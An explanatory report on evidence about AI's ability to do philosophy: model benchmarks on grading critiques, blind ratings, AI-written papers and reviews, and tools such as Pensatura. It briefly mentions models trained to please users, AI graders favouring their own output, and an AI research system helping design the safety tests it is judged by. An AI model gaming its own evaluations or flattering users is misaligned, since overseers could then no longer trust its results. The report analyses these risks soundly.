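Three large disagreements remained, and in one of them this separation failed. The position under critique was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic imagined one person born without legs and another whose government had removed their legs at birth. Since neither can walk, the critic found it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because the raters differed over how compelling the comparison was. When a critique depends on an intuition about a case, the raters' own starting views affect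 the score.

Another dispute was over a proposal to move households so that every district matches the country's ethnic mix. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because anyone who makes such a proposal has presumably already thought of that objection.

Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Repeating the exercise with philosophers from rival traditions would better test how far the agreement extends.

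### How well the models did

The table gives some of the results from September 2025. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Loss from ordering | Loss from scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| o3 | 0.094 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
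| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | 0.360 |
| Random order | 0.173 | not given |

Models that are better at other tasks were usually better at this one. The result could have been different, because training a model to please its users might have damaged its judgement, and safety training might have made it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

A random order gets half the comparisons wrong, so a model that reversed every pair would have twice that loss, or about 0.35. GPT-5's loss is a bit less than a quarter of 0.35, which means it got more than three quarters of the comparisons right when those with a larger gap between human scores count for more. The margin of error on each ordering loss is about 0.02, so the ranking of the top few models is uncertain.

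The models were less good at giving scores of the right size. When Cooper and colleagues measured squared errors, only a few leading models did better than they would have by giving every critique the dataset's average overall score, which was a little above 0.3. Part of the problem may be calibration, since squared errors heavily penalise a judge who is fairly accurate but always gives extreme scores.

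The results could also exaggerate how well the models understood the arguments. Critiques by language models were disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote were nearly always strong, so a model could do well by recognising who wrote a critique. The same problem affects the raters, who normally didn't see the source of a critique but could often guess it. Scoring models only on pairs of critiques by language models would remove much of the advantage of recognising the source.

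All of these models are at least a year older than the ones behind the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Cooper and colleagues thought in 2025 that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance, so newer ones may well have reached the level of the raters. If so, the dataset can't measure further improvement. A model that noticed a flaw all six raters had missed would lose points for disagreeing with them, and nobody could tell from its score whether it was wiser than the raters or mistaken.

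### Whether more thinking helps

Reasoning models use extra run-time compute to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they reasoned this way. The numbers are losses from ordering.

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
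| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Extended reasoning improved results in six pairs, worsened them in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, far below the margin of error. OpenAI designed o3-pro to think longer than o3. It did slightly better than o3 at ordering but almost exactly the same by the other method.

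Cooper and colleagues found this a little surprising, because they believe longer reasoning can improve the scores. Their best guess is that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that what the models learn there doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, philosophical ability is less likely to come as a by-product of progress in verifiable domains. Shulman's plan to choose among AIs by their record on checkable questions relies on a similar kind of transfer.

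However, the prompt asked every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning wrote out some reasoning before they gave a score. The experiment therefore compared a moderate amount of thinking with a larger amount. Many of the texts were also short enough that there may not have been much more to think about.

People did seem to benefit from a second look. Cooper's first scores on the shared set of critiques differed from the final average by 0.123. After she rechecked most of them, before the discussion, the difference fell to 0.077. Some of this improvement is artificial, because her later scores count towards the average. She could also see the best AI models' judgements while rechecking, though she felt they helped little compared with the rechecking itself. Even so, her experience suggests that she missed things in these arguments on first reading.

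Strohmaier claims that using more run-time compute produces better philosophy. These results count against a simple version of that claim, in which models do better at any philosophical task if they think for longer. But he mainly has in mind searching for counterexamples and formalisations, and the experiment tested only how well models grade existing critiques.

The results still matter for search when an AI has to sort what the search produces. Suppose one in ten of the critiques an AI writes is good, and an AI judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 critiques, the judge accepts 9 good and 18 bad. If ten times the compute produces 1,000 critiques, it accepts 90 good and 180 bad. Philosophers get more good critiques, but two thirds of what they have to read is still bad. If the extra compute instead improved the judge so that it accepted only 2% of the bad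 critiques, five out of six accepted critiques would be good.

The ten comparisons show little sign of that second kind of improvement in 2025 models. Developers may since have found ways to train models to reason better about conceptual questions, and this dataset was partly meant to help them do so.

### Knowing the theories and taking a side

Before this project, some of the same researchers had tested language models on puzzles like Newcomb's problem. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld and colleagues asked some questions with uncontroversial answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case, and others on which decision theorists disagree, such as what the agent should actually do.

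The uncontroversial questions test how well a model knows the theories and can apply them, while the disputed ones show only which side it favours. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models differed a lot in which side they favoured, though each was fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory more, which recommends taking one box.

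Among the language models of 2024, greater competence with these theories goes with taking one box. Professional decision theorists also know the theories very well, but they favour taking two boxes more strongly than other philosophers do. At least one of these tendencies must come from something other than recognising the right answer, perhaps the models' training data or what draws people into decision theory. One-boxers therefore cannot assume that the more competent models favour one box because they reason better.

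In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) started from a survey in which more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science responded to 30 statements about science, including "Electrons exist" and "General relativity is a true theory". They then had a language model impersonate each respondent, using information about the person's background and beliefs, and respond to the same statements.

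On average, the impersonations differed from the real people by only a few percent. They leaned slightly less towards scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world accurately, including things nobody can see. They were also noticeably more coherent than the people.

This is evidence that a model can predict what groups of experts will say, which would be useful for trying out surveys cheaply. It is weaker evidence that a model can predict what individuals will say. If half the people strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, a model that answered "neutral" for everyone would match the average perfectly and be wrong about every person. The extra coherence doesn't show better reasoning, since the model may have portrayed each person as a more typical realist or sceptic than they were. Predicting people's views is also at most one part of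 the ability to do philosophy.

### Philosophers' ratings of AI writing

The best-known early experiment used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained it further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had people try to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of language models in research, reports that experts did better than chance but not as well as expected. Experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted.

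The experts' 51% success rate is what we would expect if they recognised Dennett's answer about 39% of the time and guessed otherwise. That result was impressive for a model of that period, but the experts were asked to identify Dennett's answer, not the best one. A model can sound like Dennett without having a good argument, and Dennett himself may have been wrong.

*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who didn't find language models useful for their thinking. They said the models lacked the memory, stable beliefs and initiative they would expect from a colleague. These were opinions about earlier models as conversation partners, and the philosophers knew they were talking about AI.

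For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025. They also asked the participants to rate answers to philosophical questions without telling them which were written by people and which by an AI. In the interviews, the participants first resisted the idea of AI taking part in philosophy, then accepted it as a tool, and finally came to doubt on principle that it could think philosophically at all.

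Two versions of the study give different impressions of how participants judged the AI's originality. In the 2025 preprint, Meng and colleagues write that participants respected the AI's formal logic and command of existing knowledge, but consistently found it weak on originality and on weighing opposing views. In the version published in a 2026 conference volume, which Weinberg (2026) quotes in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, the researchers report that participants credited the AI in blind ratings with forms of originality usually associated with human philosophers, but denied in interviews that it had any philosophical standing.

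Weinberg suggests that the philosophers may have unfairly raised their standards for the AI. The researchers suggest, more charitably, that the study made participants think harder about which parts of philosophy are distinctively human. Both explanations could be true. The blind ratings are better evidence of the writing's quality, because readers who know that an AI wrote something can mark it down for that reason alone. But with only 16 participants, a finding that half preferred the AI would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

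Originality would be hard to measure even in a large blind study, because raters can only say whether an idea is new to them. A mistake like the one about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems would be harder to notice in philosophy, where two people can make the same point in different words.

Researchers could avoid this problem by training a model only on older texts and asking it whether knowledge is justified true belief. If it produced a counterexample like Gettier's, they would know that it hadn't copied him. The texts would have to predate 1948, when Russell published his similar example of a stopped clock, and a model trained on so little might not be very capable. The experiment could detect only the kind of insight that philosophers later came to recognise, so it would miss any that they still reject.

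Researchers also need to check that the human texts in such comparisons were written without AI. Max Noichl estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, so older articles are a safer choice.

### AI papers with AI graders

Using philosophers as raters is slow and expensive, which makes it tempting to use AI for the grading too. Takeshita and Matsuda (2026), in *AI哲学者* ("AI Philosopher"), did this with a system that reads a philosophy article and writes a commentary on it. The system works in four stages:

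1. It proposes five ideas for a commentary, scores them for relevance, originality, strength and significance, and develops the best one.
2. It plans the paper paragraph by paragraph.
3. It writes an opening sentence for each paragraph, with notes on how to continue.
4. It writes the full text, of about 3,000 to 4,000 words.

At each stage, the model writes a draft, looks for faults such as gaps in the logic, and revises it once. A commentary cost about a dollar with GPT-5.2.

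Takeshita and Matsuda tried the system on one of their own articles, so they could judge the results in detail. The article is about thought experiments in which a small change to the story reverses people's intuitions. Dennett thought philosophers should restrict the use of such cases. Takeshita and Matsuda instead suggest continuing to use them and deciding which intuition to trust by consulting AI or combining many people's judgements. A sensible objection in one of the AI commentaries was that neither method, as it stands, gives a reason to grant the chosen intuition any authority. This is close to the general problem with settling philosophical questions by agreement.

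Takeshita and Matsuda ran the system five times with each of three models, and GPT-5.2 graded all 15 papers. It gave its own papers the highest average, more than 85 points out of 100. To check whether GPT-5.2 was favouring its own writing, they repeated the grading with GPT-5, which also ranked GPT-5.2's papers first. They conclude that such favouritism can't fully explain the result. However, the two graders come from the same company and could easily favour the same style.

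*LitReview Arena* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution, although it concerns literature reviews rather than philosophy. Human experts ranked drafts by people first, while an automated judge strongly preferred those by GPT-5.2. On overall usefulness, the judge's verdicts gave human drafts a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490 on a chess-style scale. Taken literally, that gap means a human draft would win about once in 280,000 comparisons. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts about whether a review covered the expected papers, but had trouble telling good analysis from plausible but wrong claims. Philosophy papers consist mostly of analysis, so a score of 85 from an AI grader is weak evidence of how philosophers would rate them.

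Takeshita and Matsuda's own reading of the papers is more informative. They found the summaries of their article hard to distinguish from a human researcher's. The criticism was well organised and identified real weaknesses, but sometimes didn't go deep enough. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and plan a blind review under conditions closer to a journal's.

They also noticed that the papers by the model with the best grades varied the least. In all five runs, GPT-5.2 criticised the article's reasoning, and the five criticisms were similar. GPT-5-mini, whose papers got the lowest grades, used three different strategies. Anyone who wanted a hundred different objections might therefore do better with a mixture of models than with a hundred runs of the best one, if the weaker models' objections were good enough to be worth reading.

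### The AI Philosophy Competition

A larger test with human judges is under way. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised the first AI Philosophy Competition, with funding from Forethought, and accepted entries until 31 October 2026. Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical subject. The essays had to be mainly the work of AI, though entrants could give it some guidance and had to report how they produced the essays.

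The judges include David Chalmers, Herman Cappelen, Hilary Greaves and Branden Fitelson. The best essay will earn $3,000, the second $2,000 and the third $1,000. The judges can also distribute $5,000 among entrants with creative methods. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

Unlike the other tests, the competition will provide leading philosophers' opinions of complete essays by recent AI systems. It is less suited to measuring how good AI philosophy normally is, because an entrant can generate hundreds of essays, read them all and submit the best three. The quality of a brilliant winning essay might therefore depend heavily on the person who picked it. The reports on methods should help to show how much selection was involved. Rejecting 300 drafts over a week of reading would save much less labour than getting one good essay from a single prompt.

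AI will have written most of every essay, so the judges' ranking won't show how the essays compare with human work. To find that out, the organisers would need to include unpublished essays by philosophers without telling the judges which were which. A judge could still say that an essay was good enough for a particular journal, as Gowers did about the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but Gowers could also check that the proof was correct.

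The reports may also show whether the winners worked around weaknesses of current models, such as poor style, or found general ways to make AI better at philosophy. AI companies will probably fix those weaknesses anyway, so a general method would matter more in the long run.

If the organisers publish each judge's scores, the competition could also test the idea behind Cooper and colleagues' dataset on a more diverse group of experts. The judges surely disagree about many philosophical questions. If they still gave similar scores to an essay defending a disputed view, developers would have better reason to use such scores as a training signal.

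## AI in philosophical research so far

Researchers are testing how well AI can do philosophy, and some philosophers already use it to search the literature, develop arguments, and write and review papers. This use clearly produces a lot of text, but it is hard to tell how much philosophical progress it produces.

### Searching the literature

The most modest use of AI is finding what other philosophers have written. Ordinary chatbots are unreliable at this because they sometimes cite odd sources or works that don't exist. The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Marco Meyer built PhilLit, which uses AI to write philosophical literature reviews, mainly for people who are new to a subject.

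Himmelreich and Meyer (2026) point out in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* that nobody knows how much AI has improved at philosophical tasks like writing literature reviews, because philosophy has no measure comparable to the one used in software development. Researchers there measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. By that measure, the length of tasks the best model could complete had grown from 56 minutes to about six and a half hours over the previous year.

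A literature review can cite works that don't exist or leave out important ones. Invented works are easy to catch. If looking up each work takes two minutes, a philosopher can check a review that cites 40 works in 80 minutes. To find missing works, she would have to search the literature again herself or ask a specialist, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

Philosophers' reactions to PhilLit don't help much in judging its accuracy. Kelly Truelove had ChatGPT predict the comments on PhilLit's announcement and then compare its predictions with the real comments. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* reports that ChatGPT predicted philosophers would mostly assess PhilLit as a tool, but that this didn't match what they wrote.

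If a philosopher spends a fifth of her time searching and surveying the literature, even a tool that did this perfectly and instantly would make her work only 25% faster. For a larger speed-up, AI would also have to do some of the arguing.

### Pensatura

In a 2023 paper, Clay and Ontiveros proposed AI tools to support human philosophers. They are now trying to build an AI, called Pensatura, that does the philosophy itself. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes the aim as "philosophy on demand", meaning philosophical judgement good enough and fast enough to guide important decisions.

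He imagines an AI company deciding how much authority to give an AI research system that helped design the tests used to assess it. How much a good result counts for depends on how the company made the tests. To decide what it may do based on that result, the company also needs arguments about risk, responsibility and when delegation is justified.

Clay and Ontiveros say that they have a working prototype, which handles a question roughly as follows:

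1. It divides the work among many AI tasks, which study sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an overall answer.
2. It records the premises of each argument, along with a separate claim about how the premises, taken jointly, support the conclusion. This support claim can have its own grounds and face its own objections.
3. When it interprets an author, it keeps the sources and any rival readings, and separates what the author argued from later improvements.
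4. It uses Lean to check arguments that have a formal version, and has some machinery for assessing probabilities.
5. It saves the results so that later inquiries can use, challenge and extend them.

A record for Clay's example might look like this, though the entries are invented:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise 1 | The research system passed its safety tests |
| Premise 2 | The research system helped design those tests |
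| Conclusion | Passing the tests is weak evidence that the system is safe |
| Support claim | If a system helps design a test, passing that test is weak evidence of its safety |
| Objection to the support claim | People may have rewritten every test before using it |

Authors of ordinary papers often leave the support claim unstated. Writing it down lets a critic accept both premises and still say exactly what is wrong with the argument. Lean can verify that the conclusion follows from the premises and the support claim, once someone has translated them into formal logic. But the objection in the table is about whether the support claim is true, which Lean can't check.

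Probabilities could help with arguments that aren't strict proofs, but a person or a model would still have to estimate how likely each premise is. Small doubts add up over a long chain of reasoning and carry over to later inquiries that build on the conclusion. Pensatura's records should at least make it easier to find the conclusions that depend on a premise that turns out to be false. But if nobody notices that the premise is false, later work that uses the saved conclusions will repeat the error.

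Clay says that Pensatura already uses around 2 billion tokens a day, and expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 34 years to read 2 billion tokens. Nobody would have to read most of this text, since such counts normally include sources that the models process and drafts that they discard. Token use measures how much work a system does, and a system that made no philosophical progress could use just as many tokens.

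These are all the developers' own statements about a prototype, and nobody seems to have published an independent assessment. Clay finds Pensatura more impressive than he had imagined in 2019, when he first had access to GPT-2, an early language model. He is also asking philosophers to help define success for such a system, so there is no agreed standard for assessing it yet.

Outsiders could still learn a lot from two simple tests. The first would adapt Carlsmith's experiment by planting subtle mistakes in Pensatura's records to see whether it found them. In the second, philosophers would compare Pensatura's answers with those of a single leading model using the same amount of computation, without being told which system produced which answer. If they found no difference in quality, the elaborate records might help people check the answers but wouldn't be improving them.

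### A published article written mostly by Claude

In the summer of 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that its editor knew was mostly the work of Anthropic's model Claude. The philosopher Simon Goldstein said in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he had worked with Claude like "a heavy-handed supervisor" with a PhD student. He came up with the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts.

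Goldstein is the only listed author, and the acknowledgements mention Claude. According to Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), the journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, explained that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems to be authors. Goldstein also included an account of how he and Claude worked.

The article shows that an AI can write most of a paper that a leading journal will publish, at least with an expert in charge. It is weaker evidence that AI can find a thesis worth defending, because Goldstein supplied the thesis. The editor also knew about Claude and described the publication as an experiment, so it wasn't a blind test.

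The speedup depends on how long the supervision took. If Goldstein's part took 30% of the time he would have needed to write the whole paper himself, the paper was finished more than three times as fast as usual, and a faster model could hardly have improved on that.

Goldstein says that his goal is to discover new, important truths and that good use of AI increases the number discovered. Publication alone can't confirm that more truths have been discovered, because philosophy journals regularly publish articles that contradict each other. The same issue can include one paper defending utilitarianism and another defending Kantianism, and at most one of these moral theories is right.

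Many readers objected to the article's style. Svensson reports complaints that it was wordy, complicated and clumsy, but says this problem is not new in philosophy. Goldstein's blog post about the article had more than 340 comments by late September, and the commenters soon began discussing what philosophy is for.

Within weeks, the journal banned AI-authored content. Its new policy, quoted in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, says that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. There are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to establish who is talented. This reason to protect the journal's role in academic careers would apply even if Claude's papers were excellent. The journal *Ethics* also refuses AI-authored submissions, because AI tools can't take responsibility for them. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics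 Announces AI Policy*, the journal even considers it plagiarism to present an AI's list of objections as one's own.

Other philosophers want journals to accept good work by AI. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that the main purpose of a philosophy journal is to spread significant contributions. They propose requiring each AI manuscript to have at least one human sponsor. Sponsorship might limit the number of submissions if sponsors had to read the papers carefully and risked their reputations on them, but not if sponsoring a paper took almost no effort.

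Bans and stigma also make it harder to find out what AI has contributed. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) argues that debates about AI in philosophy have neglected the problems of scholars who are open about using it. A commenter on Daily Nous cites a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 academic papers, about 0.1%, disclosed AI assistance. By comparison, Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. If authors hide AI's role in good papers while editors notice it in bad ones, AI will look less useful than it is. But authors who disclose their use of AI may exaggerate what it did.

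### More submissions for the same readers

*Bioethics* has also received a "double-digit number" of submissions with strong evidence of machine-generated content, according to Udo Schuklenk, one of its editors. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes him as saying that little in them made sense and that the authors often gave false university affiliations. He suspected that someone was testing the journal's ability to detect such papers.

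His editorial accompanied a debate about whether editors should check references more strictly. *Bioethics* had published Ognjen Arandjelović's critique of an article in another journal, along with a proposal for such checks (The Prindle Post, 2026). Stricter checks would catch invented sources, but each submission would take longer.

Better figures on the growth in submissions come from outside philosophy. ScholarOne, a platform that many academic journals use to handle submissions, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), Dahl, who manages the platform, says that growth the year before was 17%. The management journal *Organization Science* has had 42% more submissions since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and their quality has fallen, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*.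 Some editors in applied linguistics and writing studies say that their submissions doubled or tripled in a year. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) adds that people still have to read all of them.

These figures don't show how much of the growth is due to AI, or that philosophy journals have grown at the same rate. But extra papers could slow a field down even if some of them are good. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that referees can read 1,000 papers a year. At first they receive 1,000, of which 100 are good, and they find all 100. Then AI adds another 1,000, of which 20 are good. The referees can still read only 1,000, so if they pick at random, they find about 60 good papers.

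| | Papers submitted | Good papers submitted | Good papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| With AI papers, referees pick at random | 2,000 | 120 | 60 |
| With AI papers and a screening tool | 2,000 | 120 | 108 |

In this example, philosophers write 20% more good papers, but the number that reach readers falls by 40%. The last row assumes a screening tool that passes 90% of the good papers and 30% of the bad ones. Referees have time to read the 672 papers that remain, 108 of which are good. A fairly crude filter would therefore turn the loss into a small gain, if it usually recognised good philosophy.

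Editors already screen submissions themselves, which is much quicker than refereeing. Screening works well for papers that make no sense but less well for otherwise competent papers with a mistake partway through, which AI now produces far more easily than it did a few years ago.

### AI as a referee

Some referees seem to be using AI without telling anyone. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes a case in which a well-known philosophy journal rejected a PhD student's paper, though one student's experience can't show how common the practice is in philosophy. The post also mentions a 2024 study that attributed 7–17% of sentences in reviews of computer science papers to language models.

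Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) reports on a study of AI peer review by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers in many fields from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before submission, and had Claude Opus write a review to go with each. GPT-5.5, another AI model, chose the AI's review over the human one in every pair. Three former journal editors looked at ten of the pairs and preferred the AI's review 87% of the time.

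With only ten pairs, a few unusually weak human reviews could have had a large effect on the result, even with three editors judging. If each editor judged every pair, 87% is 26 judgements out of 30. The study had not been peer reviewed, and Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks that it doesn't support its main claims. It also compared the quality of the reviews, but a journal needs reviews that lead it to accept the right papers, and a detailed, helpful review can still miss a paper's most important flaw.

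King and Worthington worry that AI reviews favour conventional and majority ideas. That would be especially harmful in philosophy. Physicists have a reason to reconsider an unpopular theory when it makes a correct prediction, but an unpopular theory of free will depends entirely on readers' judgement. If every journal used the same model, one blind spot could keep a good argument out of all of them. With different human referees, an argument rejected by one journal might still be accepted by another.

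King imagines a review process that takes a week and a half. If AI made that possible, papers would come out much sooner, but philosophers would still read them at the old pace.

Philosophers haven't settled on a common policy on using AI in research. The Marc Sanders Foundation is bringing together editors of leading journals and university presses at New York University in April 2027 to discuss whether they can coordinate their response (Weinberg 2026, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*). Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who commented on the plan, doubts that such a large and diverse profession can or should coordinate. He would prefer smaller groups to try different policies, which would also make it possible to compare the results.

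### Whether AI has solved a philosophical problem

Strohmaier conceded in October 2026 that there was no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem. He also noted that few people had tried to use AI in philosophy the way mathematicians use it, and that developers hadn't specialised their systems for philosophical innovation. The lack of solutions is therefore partly due to a lack of effort.

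The closest thing to a counterexample is the contradiction that the prover LEO-II found in Gödel's argument for God's existence in 2013, before today's language models existed. This was a real discovery about a philosophical argument, but whether the argument's axioms are consistent is a question of logic.

Goldstein's article is not a clear counterexample either. Claude wrote most of it, but Goldstein chose the thesis and developed some of the arguments. To show that an AI had solved a problem, its users would need a record of who contributed the decisive idea, a literature search to check that no one had published it before, and specialists who accepted the solution.

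Human philosophers also have trouble meeting the last of these conditions. Gettier's refutation of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief would meet it, but none of the theories meant to replace that definition would. The lack of AI solutions in philosophy is therefore weaker evidence against AI than a similar lack in mathematics would be. If an AI had already written a correct solution to the problem of free will, philosophers might still be arguing about it, or might not have read it.

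### Whether anyone has to understand the answer

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be progress if an AI found the right answer to a philosophical question but no human could follow its reasoning. They also disagree about whether to read philosophy by AI at all, which is partly a practical question.

Eric Schwitzgebel rejects AI-written philosophy because readers with limited time have to decide what to read, and which details to trust, before they have fully assessed the argument. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but knowing that an expert chose every word gives readers some evidence that the text deserves their attention. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his claim that human experts think "differently and better than LLMs". He also doubts that an author can fix the problem by approving an AI's draft,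 because people are less careful when they approve a text than when they write one.

A commenter called "Meme" used to assume that a hard-to-follow passage by a human author made sense and was worth the effort. Meme no longer has that confidence when a difficult passage is by Claude.

Another commenter, Dale Miller, objects that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether the author is human. Someone else replies that published papers vary too much for that. A calculation with invented numbers suggests that both have a point. Suppose 30% of papers by human experts and 5% of papers by AI are worth reading, and a journal accepts 60% of the worthwhile papers and 2% of the rest. Then about 93% of the published human papers and 61% of the published AI papers would be worth reading. Most published papers of both kinds would be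 worth reading, but a busy reader would still have reason to start with the human ones.

Schwitzgebel's argument applies only as long as philosophy papers by human experts are more likely to be worth reading than papers by AI. It also requires readers to know whether a human or an AI wrote a paper. Matthew Braham, another commenter, reports that his colleagues scored between 53% and 66% on a test of spotting AI-written hotel reviews, where guessing would get about 50%. AI authorship may be easier to detect in philosophy papers because they are longer, but a ban that relies on detection will miss some AI-written papers.

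Other philosophers question the goal itself. In his introduction to Clay's post, Weinberg says he has doubts about the "answer-based conception of philosophy" behind Pensatura and about the drive for philosophical efficiency. Lazar is starting an annual conference and book series on the philosophy of AI, both of which treat philosophical progress as "more than just the accumulation of true claims". In a statement quoted in *New* (Weinberg 2026), he says that meeting in person is especially important when AI can produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one attempt.

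A commenter on Leiter Reports gives one reason for this view. Even if philosophy does aim at important truths, it may be valuable for philosophers to grasp something by working it out, alone or with others. A philosopher who got the answer to the problem of free will from a machine would miss this value, which may outweigh any gain in efficiency.

In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom says he thinks that if AI would make a paper better, an author should use it unless there are strong enough reasons against it. He describes a debate in which the philosopher Ángel Pinillos imagined a medical journal that rejected a cure for a deadly disease because an AI had written the paper. Everyone would call that a grave error, so Pinillos asked why philosophy should be different. Some philosophers answered that philosophy is more like a conversation or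 a game, and one compared using AI to looking up the answer to a word puzzle. Bloom replies that scholars sometimes have to give up the pleasure of working things out for themselves.

The comparison with medicine leaves out how people learn that a cure works. Doctors can test a drug nobody understands by giving it to half the patients in a trial and counting how many recover, but there is no such trial for a theory of free will. If nobody can follow the AI's argument, people have little reason to believe its answer, so even someone who cares only about true answers has a reason to want understanding.

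A commenter on the Daily Nous post *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) suggests that a philosophy paper is valuable for the understanding it gives its readers, whoever wrote it. By that standard, a clear explanation by an AI could be better than an obscure one by a famous philosopher. If AI made the discoveries, philosophers would lose the experience of making them first. Daniel Greco argues that if this loss is significant, the discoveries must be significant too.

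Clay's case for Pensatura is strongest when a decision can't wait. An AI company that has to decide this month how much authority to give a research system will rely on some view about evidence and responsibility, whether or not philosophers have finished discussing it. A careful answer that states its own uncertainty would probably be better than whatever view the managers already held. The company needs only enough understanding to tell whether the advice is sound, even if philosophers still disagree.

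Pensatura's records could help managers find the claims they need to discuss, if the records work as Clay and Ontiveros intend. An answer might depend on 5,000 recorded claims, of which only five are both disputed and important enough to change the decision. The managers could discuss those five in an afternoon, if the system had picked out the right ones.
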